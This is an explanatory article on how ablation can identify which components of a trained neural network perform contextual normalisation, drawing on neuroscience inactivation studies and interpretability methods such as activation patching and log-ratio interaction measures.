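# Ablation methods for finding which parts of a trained neural network perform contextual normalisation

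## What contextual normalisation is and what removing a part can show

Contextual normalisation is the rescaling of a response by a summary of its surroundings, so that the same input yields a different output in a different context. For example, a neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical stage of vision) that fires strongly to a small striped patch fires less when the stripes extend beyond the patch, even though the patch itself is unchanged. Normalisation can account for this effect, called surround suppression, according to *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization*. Artificial neural networks show the same kind of rescaling, either because a designer built it in or because training produced it. To find the parts responsible, an experimenter can use ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a trained network, running the network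 again on the same inputs and observing whether the context still changes the response. Both ablation and the theory of normalisation come from neuroscience.

### The parts of a network

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, which compute with weights, numbers that are fixed after training. Running the network once from input to output is called a forward pass. The values the layers produce along the way are called activations, and they vary with the input. A neuron is a single unit of a layer. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum.

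Most current language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of activations for each one. Each layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one token's stream to another's. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the stream to an addressable memory, in which each head reads from and writes to only a small subspace. A normalisation layer rescales a set of activations, usually by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

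A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on: a layer, an attention head, a neuron, a connection, or a direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' activations.

### The divisive formula

Carandini and Heeger (2011), in *Normalization as a canonical neural computation*, review a model in which one shared quantity, usually containing the total activity of many neurons, divides the response of each. In its barest form:

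response = drive / (constant + pool)

The drive is the signal the neuron receives from the input. The normalisation pool is the set of activities whose summary divides the drive. The constant keeps the denominator away from zero and sets how large that summary must be to noticeably affect the response. The response is roughly proportional to the drive when the summary is much smaller than the constant, and close to the ratio of the drive to the summary when the summary is much larger.

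Models of real neurons usually raise the terms to a power. *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* gives the version

yᵢ = zᵢ² / (σ² + Σⱼ zⱼ²)

where yᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i, the drives z lie between 0 and 1, and the constant σ is about 0.1 in V1. Take a neuron with a drive of 0.3 while the rest of its pool is silent. Its response is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.90. If a second stimulus now drives another neuron in the pool to 0.3 and leaves the first neuron's drive alone, the response drops to 0.09 / 0.19 = 0.47. Physiologists know this as cross-orientation suppression. A V1 cell responds to stripes of one orientation, yet stripes of other orientations weaken that response when the two overlap. Louie and Glimcher (2019), in *Normalization Principles in Computational Neuroscience*, explain why the earlier, mostly linear models failed here: they described only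 the stimuli that excite a cell, whereas the pool lets one set of inputs drive the cell and another, much broader set scale it.

*Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (Pal, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) describes normalisation as a computation that various mechanisms can implement. In the paper's model of visual cortex, no single unit performs the division. Several populations of cells jointly turn the circuit's recurrent amplification up or down, and the steady state matches the normalisation formula exactly in a special case and closely otherwise. A good fit between the formula and a network's responses therefore doesn't show where the division happens, and an intervention is needed to find out.

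A toy network with one output is enough to fix the quantities:

R = G x / (1 + P)

Here G is a gain, x is the drive and P is the pool. Let G = 1 and x = 4, and let P equal the context c. The output R is 2 when c = 1 and 1 when c = 3. The context effect measures how much the response to a fixed input changes when only the context changes. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the two responses, which here is ln(2/1) = 0.69. G and x cancel out of the ratio, so the effect depends only on the constant and the two values of the pool. The toy network is simpler than the V1 formula in that its drive does not enter its own pool, so R grows in proportion to x and never saturates.

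Neuroscientists disagree about whether division of this kind should be called "contextual modulation". Louie and Glimcher call it that, but *Contrasting information theoretic decompositions of modulatory and arithmetic interactions* (2018) retracts its authors' earlier assumption that divisive normalisation is an example. The paper splits the information in an output into a unique part, which one input supplies alone, and a synergistic part, which only both inputs together supply. Divisive functions transmit synergistic information but no unique information, unlike contextual modulation as the authors understand it. In the toy network, doubling both the drive and the denominator leaves R unchanged, so neither x nor c can be recovered from R alone. The disagreement is about the word "modulation". Both sides accept that the output depends on the drive relative to the context, which is all the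 definition of contextual normalisation requires.

### Normalisation and selection

Context can also determine which input determines the output, which is a different computation. The usual example is an experiment by Mante and colleagues in which monkeys watched moving coloured dots and a cue indicated whether to report the direction of motion or the colour. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version for artificial networks. The network receives one number for motion, one for colour and a code for the cue, and must settle at +1 or −1 according to the sign of the cued number. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) states the general rule, which is to output the value of stimulus A in context A and that of stimulus B in context B.

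When motion and colour point in opposite directions, changing the cue flips the output from +1 to −1. Dividing by a positive pool cannot reverse a sign, but subtracting a mean can, and many normalisation layers subtract one, so a reversal rules out only pure division. Under perfect selection, the size of the irrelevant input does not affect the output, whereas under normalisation that input enters the pool and shrinks the response.

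In neuroscience, "selection" can also mean a winner-take-all competition, in which one of several active candidates suppresses the rest without any cue. Nanni and Lee (2026), in *How the fly holds a single goal*, asked whether a circuit in the fruit fly performs normalisation or this kind of selection. The circuit's FC2 neurons hold the direction in which the fly intends to walk. In the wiring diagram of one fly brain, Nanni and Lee found that four cells, named FB5A, contact all 85 FC2 neurons with roughly equal strength, and that FC2 lacks the local mutual excitation on which a ring-shaped winner-take-all circuit depends. In their divisive model, two goals of unequal strength both survive, with about 60 and 40 per cent of the activity. The model collapses to a single goal only when the exponent on the drive reaches about 12, six times its working value. Such steep normalisation resembles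 selection in its output, but at the highest exponents the stronger goal can lose because small anatomical biases take over.

Nanni and Lee also propose a removal test. When two goals compete, silencing a uniform normaliser should raise overall activity but preserve the ratio between the two groups of neurons, whereas silencing a local selector should change that ratio. The test is still only a proposal, and even the claim that FB5A is inhibitory relies on a classifier's low-confidence prediction. The same reasoning applies to artificial networks, where recording a second response alongside the first takes almost no extra effort.

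### Where the division can sit

A trained network can perform contextual normalisation through a built-in normalisation layer, learned weights, or an interaction between the two.

Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, writes the built-in layer as

zₜ = γ (xₜ − μ_S) / σ_S + β

where μ_S and σ_S are the mean and standard deviation over a set S of activations, and γ and β are a scale and an offset. The set S is the normalisation pool. In transformers it normally lies within a single token's vector, so that the context which rescales an activation consists of the other activations at the same position. In some other networks S runs along the whole input, and distant positions then rescale one another. In place of the sizeable constant of the V1 formula, implementations add only a tiny number to prevent division by zero. Designers can also fix the division and leave the pool to training.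 *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* does this in a model that predicts how neurons in macaque V1 respond to natural images: a layer of feature detectors feeds a divisive stage, and training determines which features divide which. Because the division has a known place in that model, its authors could read the pool directly from the fitted weights.

Learned normalisation is harder to locate, since no part of the architecture is labelled as performing it. Layers without explicit division can approximate it over the range of inputs covered in training, for instance through neurons that respond to the context and reduce the activity of others. An attention head does contain a division, because it computes its attention weights by dividing exponentials by their sum. Adding a token that attracts attention therefore reduces the weights on all the others, and training can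 produce heads that use this effect to normalise.

In the interaction between a component and the next normalisation layer, the component adds a vector whose size depends on the context to the residual stream, and the layer divides the whole stream by the enlarged scale. Suppose the layer divides the stream by its length, the stream has length 3, and the component adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The sum has length 5, so everything already in the stream leaves the layer at three fifths of the size it would have had without the component. This effect needs both parts, because the component alone leaves the rest of the stream unchanged and the layer gets its context-dependent scale from the component.

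### Why finding the context in a component is not enough

A component's activations can reveal the context even if the network never uses that information. The standard tool for finding such components is a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. High accuracy shows only that the information is present. Millière and Buckner give the example of someone throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) add that a probe may pick up a property that merely correlates with the target, and that a very flexible probe may carry out computations that the rest of the system never performs.

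The problem is acute for normalisation because a context that rescales responses changes all of them. In the toy network with x held fixed, the output R differs between the two contexts, so a probe on R, or on anything computed from R, identifies the context perfectly, even though none of those parts performs the division. A probe may work equally well on a copy of c that has no connection to the output.

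One way to test whether a network uses a property that a probe detects is to erase the information the probe finds. In iterative nullspace projection, which Millière and Buckner describe, an investigator trains a linear probe for a property, removes the directions the probe relies on from the activations, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats this to remove the linearly readable information. The network then makes its predictions from the edited activations. If the predictions get worse, the network was probably using the property. This is an ablation in which the components are directions in activation space.

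### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for contextual normalisation if removing it makes the context effect shrink or vanish. It is sufficient for a change in behaviour if changing it alone produces that change. The usual test of sufficiency is a transplant, and Millière and Buckner give a simple example. A language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the investigator stores its activations. The model then runs on the same sentence about Germany, with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component is sufficient for the change. To study contextual normalisation, the investigator transplants an activation from a run in one context into a run in another. A successful transplant does not show that the component is necessary, as He and colleagues warn, because the same behaviour may come about by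 other means.

Both properties depend on the rest of the network. If either of two components can supply the divisor, neither is necessary while the other is intact. Necessity can also be trivial, as when removing the first layer destroys all sensible output, including any context effect. For this reason neuroscientists value a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task 1 but spares task 2, and damage to another part does the reverse.

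Removing a single component can affect a network a lot or very little, depending on the component. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues trained a small network, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, to recognise handwritten digits. They then removed one neuron at a time by setting its incoming weights to zero. The intact network classified 94.6 per cent of test images correctly. Removing one neuron lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and nearly wiped out recognition of four digits. Removing another lowered it by 11.6 points, mostly on the digit 1, and removing a third lowered it by only 1.4. These figures rank neurons by importance for the task but don't show how each one contributed. In terms of the toy network, a neuron might have supplied the drive x, the gain G or the pool P, and only the loss of P would be a loss of normalisation.

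### Ablation, retraining, lesions and inactivation

The word "ablation" comes from surgery, where it means the removal of tissue. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) credits Newell with applying it to technical systems, where it means removing one part of a complex system and observing how the system's performance changes. The connectionists who revived neural networks in the 1980s disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually, much as it does in damaged brains. They called this graceful degradation. Researchers later began removing chosen units to learn what they do, which follows the practice in neuroscience more closely.

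Papers that introduce a new architecture often use "ablation" in a different sense. Hütten and colleagues observe that these papers apply the word to changed settings, omitted modules and rerouted connections, typically made before training and often to justify a design. For example, the developers of DETR, a transformer that detects objects in images, compared versions with different numbers of blocks, modified before training. Hütten and colleagues instead set random portions of the trained model's attention weights to zero, 100 times at each level of damage.

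Tian distinguishes ablation from retraining. Ablation removes or replaces a component of a trained network and runs the network again without further training, to test what that particular network does with the component. Retraining trains the network from scratch without the component, to test what a network of that design can learn to do without it. Tian found that the two can give widely different results. A network trained without a normalisation layer may learn to perform the division with its ordinary weights. Its good performance would then show that the design can work without the layer, but would not be evidence that the original network didn't use it.

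Some experiments fall between the two. Meyes and colleagues removed filters from VGG-19, a large image classifier, then trained the damaged network further with the layers before the damage frozen. One round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even when they had removed up to 80 per cent of the filters in one layer. A permanent brain lesion is more like this sequence than like plain ablation, because the patient or animal keeps learning with the damage, and a later test measures the loss together with the recovery.

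Reversible inactivation is the closest biological counterpart of ablation. The experimenter briefly silences tissue with cooling, drugs or light, tests the animal, and then lets the tissue recover, so the animal serves as its own control. Neuroscientists have used this method on parts of the visual system to test theories of normalisation. Artificial networks allow a stricter comparison because the experimenter can keep an exact copy of the intact network and run identical inputs through the intact and ablated versions.

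## Brain experiments that switch off a normalisation circuit

Of the reversible-inactivation experiments on normalisation, one on V1 is the closest model for ablation in artificial networks because it tested which term of the normalisation formula the silencing had changed. Later experiments that used light for silencing show how it disturbs the surrounding tissue, and how to distinguish a site needed for a whole task from one needed only for context dependence.

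### Cooling, drugs and light

Experimenters cool the cortex by pumping chilled liquid through thin loops of tubing implanted against it. This can silence a large area, but cooling and rewarming take time, so trials with and without the area active have to run in separate blocks. Experimenters can also silence cortex with a drug, usually muscimol, which imitates the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Its effect lasts a whole session, so they have to compare one day with another.

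Optogenetics allows a finer comparison. Experimenters give a chosen class of neurons the gene for a channel that opens when light strikes it. Some channels quiet the cells that carry them. Others excite the cells, so experimenters put them into inhibitory neurons, which then silence their neighbours. Light works within milliseconds, so experimenters can apply it on a random half of the trials in a single session. Brief silencing also leaves the animal little time to compensate for the lost activity, which it may do during a longer inactivation.

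### Cooling the feedback to V1

A V1 neuron responds to a small region of the visual field, its receptive field. As a striped patch centred on that region gets larger, the neuron's response rises to a peak and then falls, a drop called surround suppression. V1 sends signals to areas V2 and V3, whose neurons have larger receptive fields, and both areas send signals back. This feedback could carry information to a V1 neuron about stripes well outside its own receptive field.

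In *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization* (2014), Nassi, Gómez-Laberge and colleagues removed the feedback by cooling parts of V2 and V3 below 20°C in two alert macaques. The monkeys fixated a point while drifting stripes of various diameters appeared, at a high and a low contrast. The experimenters recorded 64 units in V1 (a unit is a single neuron, or a few that the electrode cannot tell apart), before and during cooling. They then fitted each unit with a normalisation model in both states:

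R(x) = R₀ + k_D [w_D erf(x / 2w_D)]² / (1 + k_N [w_N erf(x / 2w_N)]²)

Here x is the diameter of the patch and R₀ is the firing rate without a stimulus. The numerator is the drive, and the denominator contains the normalisation pool. The error function, erf, rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so each term grows with the patch until the patch covers the region that contributes to that term. The widths w_D and w_N set the sizes of those regions, and the gains k_D and k_N set the strength of each term.

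The typical values at high contrast were as follows. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if cooling had no effect.

| | Feedback intact | Feedback cooled | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak response (spikes per second) | 54 | 59 | 0.06 |
| Response to large patches (spikes per second) | 12 | 19 | <0.001 |
| Gain of the drive | 1730 | 1770 | 0.7 |
| Gain of the pool | 12.9 | 7.99 | 0.2 |
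| Width of the drive (degrees) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.8 |
| Width of the pool (degrees) | 1.96 | 1.72 | 0.006 |

Cooling made the neurons respond more strongly to large patches, and the width of the pool was the only parameter that changed reliably. Nassi and colleagues concluded that feedback from V2 and V3 extends the area over which V1 normalises.

The firing rates alone could not have supported this conclusion, since a stronger drive or a weaker pool would also raise the response to a large patch. With the intact values from the table, and without spontaneous firing, the formula gives 45 spikes per second for a patch of 0.46 degrees and 3.5 for a patch of 8 degrees. Narrowing the pool to 1.72 degrees raises the response to the large patch by 28 per cent and changes the response to the small one by less than 0.2 per cent. Weakening the pool's gain enough to produce the same 28 per cent rise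 would also raise the small-patch response by about 12 per cent, so an experimenter needs to test small patches as well as large ones to distinguish the two.

The measurements are less clear-cut than this calculation. Under cooling, the peak response rose slightly and the typical gain of the pool fell by more than a third. The gains varied between units by about two orders of magnitude, so the test could have missed a real change. The model also fits eight parameters to 12 to 18 data points per unit. The table on its own is therefore only moderate evidence that the gain did not change.

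Nassi and colleagues ran two further checks. They refitted the model while forcing one parameter at a time to keep the same value with and without feedback. The unrestricted model explained 90 per cent of the variance in the responses. Fixing either of the two gains, or the width of the drive, lowered this to 86 or 87 per cent, and fixing the width of the pool lowered it to 82. They also measured the responses of 36 units to small patches, confined to the centre of the receptive field, at eight contrasts. A weaker pool gain should have raised these responses, but the average maximum was 52 spikes per second both with and without feedback, and sensitivity to contrast did not change systematically either. The second check is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on separating the parameters of the size curves.

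Lowering the contrast of the stimulus cut the gain of the drive by 73 per cent and that of the pool by 62 per cent, while their widths grew by only 21 and 9 per cent. The effects of contrast persisted under cooling, and the peak response fell by 22 spikes per second with or without it. Contrast thus acts mainly on the gains, and feedback on the width of the pool. This pattern resembles a double dissociation, although one of the two manipulations is a change of stimulus and not a lesion. Feedback affected the width of the pool only when the stimulus was strong. At low contrast, cooling hardly changed the width (2.14 against 2.11 degrees).

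The team found no effect of cooling in another part of V1, where the receptive fields lay outside the region of the visual field that the cooled tissue covered. This is evidence against the possibility that cold spread into V1 and disturbed the neurons directly. The team also retested 19 units after rewarming and confirmed that the changes were reversible.

Most of the suppression remained without the feedback. The context effect in this experiment is the logarithm of the ratio between the peak response and the response to large patches. Calculated from the averages in the table, it was 1.50 before cooling and 1.13 during cooling. Other feedback and the horizontal connections within V1 presumably produce the remaining suppression. V2 and V3 do not necessarily perform any division themselves. Their signals may reach V1's own inhibitory neurons, or control how effective its horizontal connections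 are. The study also assumed normalisation and did not test it against rival models of surround suppression, so the finding that the pool changed depends on that model.

### Side effects in neighbouring tissue

Silencing a piece of cortex also deprives its neighbours of input. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* (Andrei, Debes and colleagues, 2021) measured the consequences in V1 of two monkeys. The researchers used a virus to give excitatory neurons a channel called GtACR2, which quiets the cell by letting in chloride under blue light. The monkeys had to detect a striped patch that appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the light came on with the patch in a random half of the trials. Firing near the light fell from 18.1 to 11.6 spikes per second, so even the targeted area was only partly silenced.

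Andrei and colleagues found 214 units about 300 micrometres away whose responses changed with the light. Of these, 42.5 per cent fired less at almost every contrast and 8.9 per cent fired more. Another 28.5 per cent fired more to faint patches and less to strong ones, and the remaining 20.1 per cent did the opposite. All four patterns occurred in the same sessions, with the same stimulus and treatment. The light had no significant effect at this distance without a visual stimulus, so a check for side effects on a blank screen would have missed them.

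The delay in particular suggests that the suppression reached the distant site through other neurons. It peaked after 93 milliseconds in the suppressed cells there, compared with 31 milliseconds in the directly lit cells. The distant cells also lacked the suppression that outlasts the light by hundreds of milliseconds in directly lit cells. Stray light could have produced some of the suppression, since the distant neurons probably carried the channel too.

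These side effects make it harder to infer a region's function from silencing it. If silencing region A shrinks a context effect, A may compute the normalisation, but the light may also have changed neighbouring region B, and B may be the part that matters. A may also have contributed to both the drive x and the pool P. In the toy network R = G x / (1 + P), with G = 1, x = 4 and P = 1, the output is 2. If silencing takes 1 from the drive and 0.8 from the pool, the output rises to 2.5. If it takes 2 from the drive and 0.2 from the pool, the output falls to 1.1. Silencing the same tissue can therefore raise or lower the output, depending on how much it contributed to each term.

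Andrei and colleagues built a model of this kind of mixed contribution. Its output neuron represents a cell at the distant site. This neuron receives excitation from earlier stages of vision, and both excitation and inhibition from the local network. The network's inhibition is a fixed proportion of its excitation. To imitate the light, they subtracted a constant amount from the firing of the network's excitatory cells. This reduces both the excitation that reaches the output neuron and the inhibition that those cells recruit, so the neuron's response can rise or fall.

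They then varied how steeply the network's activity grew with contrast. This change alone produced all four patterns when the ratio of excitation to inhibition was between 1.95 and 2. Varying the ratio alone never produced all four, and neither did varying the strength of the input from earlier stages. The patterns therefore do not require four kinds of circuit, but the model does not establish that real neurons differ in this steepness. It lumps the whole local network into one input, and the authors allow that differences in the cells' own contrast responses could be responsible.

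The light's effect on the monkeys' behaviour was also mixed. Across sessions and contrasts, it impaired detection in 31.6 per cent of cases and improved it in 26.3 per cent. In the ten sessions where most distant units were suppressed at all contrasts, the monkeys reported the faintest patch on 9.3 per cent of trials with the light on and 19.5 per cent of trials with it off. In the other eleven sessions, the light made no consistent difference. The impairment in the ten sessions is only just significant (p = 0.04), and the experimenters grouped the sessions afterwards, based on the recordings, so the link between uniform suppression and behaviour needs replication.

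Andrei and colleagues recommend placing a second electrode away from the light to monitor side effects. In the paper's published reviews, one referee found the mixture of effects unsurprising and objected that this remedy could not work, because silencing the cells might affect every site connected to them, even in remote areas, and no experimenter can record from all of those sites.

### One whisker stimulus in two contexts

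Bech, Dard and colleagues (2026), in *Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation*, silenced 39 sites, 1 millimetre apart, across the upper surface of the left hemisphere in mice, rather than choosing a region in advance. The mice felt a 3-millisecond flick of one whisker while either pink or brown noise played in the background. Licking a spout after the flick earned water with only one of the noises. Licking after a brief tone earned water in both noise contexts, and some trials had no stimulus. The context changed every 20 trials.

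The 41 trained mice licked after the whisker flick on 84 per cent of trials in the rewarded context and 32 per cent in the unrewarded one. They licked after the tone almost equally often in both, at 96 and 94 per cent, so they had not lost interest in the unrewarded blocks. When the experimenters replaced both noises with white noise for seven of the mice, those mice could no longer tell the contexts apart.

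For the silencing, Bech and colleagues used mice whose inhibitory neurons carried a light-activated excitatory channel. On half of the trials the beam struck one of the grid points, and on the others it pointed outside the brain, which controlled for the mere presence of light. They compared each site's effect in the two contexts:

- Silencing the areas that receive whisker signals, or premotor areas at the front of the cortex, reduced licking to the whisker flick in both contexts. The mice need these sites to detect the flick or respond to it, whatever the noise.
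- Silencing the retrosplenial cortex, a region near the midline with links to navigation and memory, increased licking to the flick only in the unrewarded context. A sensory area for the tongue and jaw gave the same result. These sites help the mice to treat one stimulus differently in two contexts.

If the team had silenced the sites only in the rewarded context, they would have found the first group and missed the second. The same comparison between contexts applies to normalisation. In the toy network, halving the gain G halves the response in both contexts and leaves the context effect at 0.69, whereas removing the pool eliminates the effect. A drop in the response therefore shows that the output needs the ablated component, but only a change in the difference between contexts suggests that the component is the pool.

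A possible weakness of the retrosplenial result is that licking in the rewarded context was already frequent, which left less room for an increase. But the mice rarely licked on trials without a stimulus, and silencing had little effect on those trials despite the ample room for a rise. This argues against a general release of licking. The finding also held when the experimenters silenced the region with muscimol, and light had no significant effect in mice without the channel.

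Bech and colleagues also imaged activity across the cortex. The early response of the whisker areas was similar in both contexts. The retrosplenial cortex was the first imaged region where activity differed between contexts, 60 milliseconds after the flick and before the mice began to open their jaws. The team then silenced this region while imaging the rest of the cortex. Licking increased, but activity in the whisker and tongue-jaw motor areas did not, so it remains unclear how the retrosplenial cortex influences licking. Deeper brain regions, which neither the grid nor the imaging covered, may also contribute.

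Context selects the response here rather than scaling it. The noise determines whether the whisker flick should lead to a lick, and it barely changes the response to the tone. The experiment does not show the noise entering a pool that divides the whisker signal. The grid is a model for how to search for context-dependent sites, but its use here does not establish that the retrosplenial cortex is a normalisation circuit.

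### Normalised signals without silencing

Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018), in *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from a region at the underside of the frontal lobe that helps to represent the value of rewards. Two monkeys chose between a certain amount of water and a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of paying out. Pie charts showed the amounts. The experimenters analysed 101 neurons and fitted their firing with

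R = R_max (β + EV₁) / (σ + EV₁ + EV₂)

where EV₁ is the expected value of the option that raises the neuron's firing, EV₂ is that of the alternative, and R_max, β and σ are constants fitted to each neuron. A better alternative enlarges the denominator and lowers the response to an unchanged option.

In the one second after the pie charts appeared, 28 per cent of the neurons fired more as one option improved and less as the other improved. Yamada and colleagues collected 81 such signals from three periods of the task. The divisive formula fitted them better than a plain difference between the values or two other forms of relative coding, and it explained 40 per cent of the variance in the average responses. The comparison with models of absolute value is less informative, because the team had already selected signals that responded in opposite directions to the two options.

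The normalised signal also depended on a second kind of context, whether the monkey had a real choice. On some trials, a coloured cue showed the monkeys that only one of the two options would give a reward. The pie charts were the same, but the neurons' sensitivity to value fell by roughly 45 per cent for the gamble and 36 per cent for the certain reward, and the formula fitted less well.

None of this shows where the division happens. The orbitofrontal neurons might divide one value by the sum of both, or they might receive values that another area has already divided, and their firing could be the same either way. To tell which, an experimenter would have to silence a candidate source and see whether a better alternative still lowered the neurons' response to the same option.

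## Measuring the context effect before removing anything

Testing whether a component performs contextual normalisation requires a measure that changes when an ablation alters the rescaling but not when it alters something else. Task performance is unsuitable because almost any damage lowers it. The context effect comes much closer to meeting this requirement, provided that the inputs isolate the context and the effect is measured on a scale suited to division.

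### Inputs that differ only in context

The basic design uses inputs that share a target but differ in what surrounds it. Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025), in *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, built such a set for PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video. They showed it a square and studied units whose receptive field contained only one edge of the square. By swapping the light and dark regions, they could place the square on either side of that edge without changing any pixel in the receptive field. Any difference in the response therefore came from outside the receptive field.

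A context may also drive a unit directly, even with no target present, and an experimenter could mistake this for rescaling. *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (2024) describes a check borrowed from physiology. The researchers showed network units a ring of stripes with an empty centre and looked for the hole size at which the ring alone no longer raised the response significantly above baseline. Patches larger than that hole still suppressed the response. Ye and colleagues deleted the central edge and found that the remaining fragments of the square affected the units less than when the edge was present.

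In a language model, the target might be a question and the context the text before it. Position and length also affect the activations, so all versions of the prompt should have the same number of tokens and keep the target in the same place. Some versions should change the context in ways that ought to make no difference. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) wrote six variants of each prompt in a test of everyday reasoning. Three variants changed the correct answer, for example by turning "The painting is North of Ali" into "The painting is South of Ali". The other three changed only the content, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain. They inserted each attention head's output from a variant into a run on the original prompt, and recorded how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed. Each head received one score for each kind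 of change, and a head that reacted to any change scored high on both.

Studdiford and Lupyan studied reasoning, but their design can also be used for normalisation. A suitable neutral change would then be one that preserves the summary of the surroundings, such as rearranging the surround without altering its total activity. The experimenter should confirm on the intact network that the change is neutral. In Studdiford and Lupyan's prompts, the choice of object affected the answers of both people and models, although it should not have mattered.

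A matched set also limits what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that swapping activations between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds components that distinguish the two leaders but misses those that establish that the answer is a country. Likewise, a set that varies only the context's strength will miss a pool that depends on the context's orientation.

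### From a pair of contexts to a sweep

Measuring the response at several levels of context gives a curve. Comparing only two levels can mislead if the response rises before it falls, as it does when a striped patch grows. *Recurrent networks improve neural response prediction* (2021) used 21 patch diameters, from 5 to 45 pixels in steps of 2, and a contrast of 30 per cent, chosen partly because the resulting suppression came closest to published recordings. That choice makes the match with the brain less impressive, but would not bias a comparison between an intact network and an ablated one.

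Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018), in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames*, combined a sweep with an ablation. They showed PredNet bars of various lengths, set the feedback weights from one layer to the layer below to zero, and repeated the measurement. Their index was the percentage by which the response to the longest bar fell short of the largest response:

suppression = 100 × (R_max − R_longest) / R_max

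Removing the feedback lowered the index by a median of 16 per cent in the units that carry prediction errors and 33 per cent in the units that hold the values to be predicted. In the units from which PredNet makes its predictions, the index fell by only 2 per cent, which was not significant. However, those units showed little suppression on average in the intact network, so there was little for the removal to reduce.

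The same fall in this index can reflect very different changes in the context effect. A fall from 50 to 40 per cent lowers the logarithm of the ratio by 0.18, while a fall from 90 to 80 per cent lowers it by 0.69. The index also depends on whichever bar gives the largest response, and that bar may differ after the ablation. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* (Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper, 2026) reports such a shift in another video-predicting network, whose units preferred larger stimuli after the feedback was removed. An experimenter who has measured the whole curve can compare the same two stimuli before and after the ablation.

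### The interaction between ablation and context

For normalisation, the question is whether the ablation changes the response by a different factor in different contexts. Statisticians call this an interaction, here between ablation and context:

I = ln(R₁ / R₂) intact − ln(R₁ / R₂) ablated

R₁ and R₂ are the responses to the same target in contexts 1 and 2. In the toy network, R = G x / (1 + P), the intact responses are 2 and 1. Halving the gain G makes them 1 and 0.5. The difference falls from 1 to 0.5, so an experimenter who relied on it would wrongly conclude that G contributes to contextual normalisation. The ratio R₁/R₂ stays at 2, so I is zero. If the pool P is set to zero instead, both responses are 4 and I is 0.69.

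A change in performance would not have distinguished these cases, since both ablations move the output away from what the rest of the network was trained to receive. When Ye and colleagues ablated PredNet's context-sensitive units, prediction error generally rose more than when they ablated other units. This is evidence that the context-sensitive units help with prediction, but it does not show whether they produce the context effect or inherit it from other units.

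Whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale. *To transform or not to transform* gives an example in which a related word speeds up younger adults' reaction times from 700 to 600 milliseconds and older adults' from 910 to 780. The older group gains more milliseconds, but both groups gain the same proportion, so the interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale. The paper explains that many researchers still prefer raw times because they take a difference in milliseconds to be the extra time that a mental operation needs. The same reasoning favours logarithms when the hypothesised operation is division. Experimenters should therefore choose the scale in advance, based on the operation they hypothesise.

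According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a transformation that preserves the order of the values can remove an interaction unless the lines on its graph cross. They cross if an ablation lowers the response in one context and raises it in the other. Fixing the toy network's pool at 2 does this, because both responses become 1.33. A complete loss of the context effect also holds under any such transformation, because equal responses stay equal. A partial loss may not hold if both responses move in the same direction. In that case, the experimenter can repeat the test under several plausible transformations, as *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* did with reaction times.

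### When the log ratio fails

The log ratio works because the context divides the whole response. If a later stage adds a constant 1 to the toy network's output, as the offset β in a normalisation layer might, the responses become 3 and 2, with a context effect of 0.41. Halving G then gives 2 and 1.5, and the effect drops to 0.29 even though the pool is untouched. Subtracting the response to the context alone before taking the ratio corrects this.

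The context might also subtract from the response rather than divide it. If R = G x − c and the responses are 3 and 1, halving G changes them to 1 and −1. The difference is the right measure here because it stays at 2, whereas the second pair has no log ratio. The experimenter can find out which case applies by varying the strength of the target in the intact network. Doubling x leaves the ratio unchanged in the divisive network, where the responses become 4 and 2, and leaves the difference unchanged in the subtractive network, where they become 7 and 5.

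Responses near zero make the ratio unstable. Responses of 0.02 and 0.01 have the same ratio as 2 and 1, but in the first pair an error of 0.01 in the smaller response would erase the effect. Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues also removed the feedback from an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its current input, and the average response fell to 0.11. A suppression index is not very informative when responses are that small. It is best to set a minimum response beforehand and report how many units fall below it, because excluding those units without reporting them would hide the worst damage.

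### The output of a language model

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so a higher logit for another token lowers the target token's probability even if the target's own logit stays the same. An experimenter who measures probabilities will therefore find context effects that have nothing to do with the components under test.

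The difference between the logits of two answers avoids this problem. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, because the shared total cancels out. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a task in which a model chooses between two names. The average logit difference is 3.5, which makes the correct name about 33 times as probable as the other. The choice of measure can change which site looks important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports an experiment in which the relative effect of one token position was 4.33 by probability but 1.22 by logit difference.

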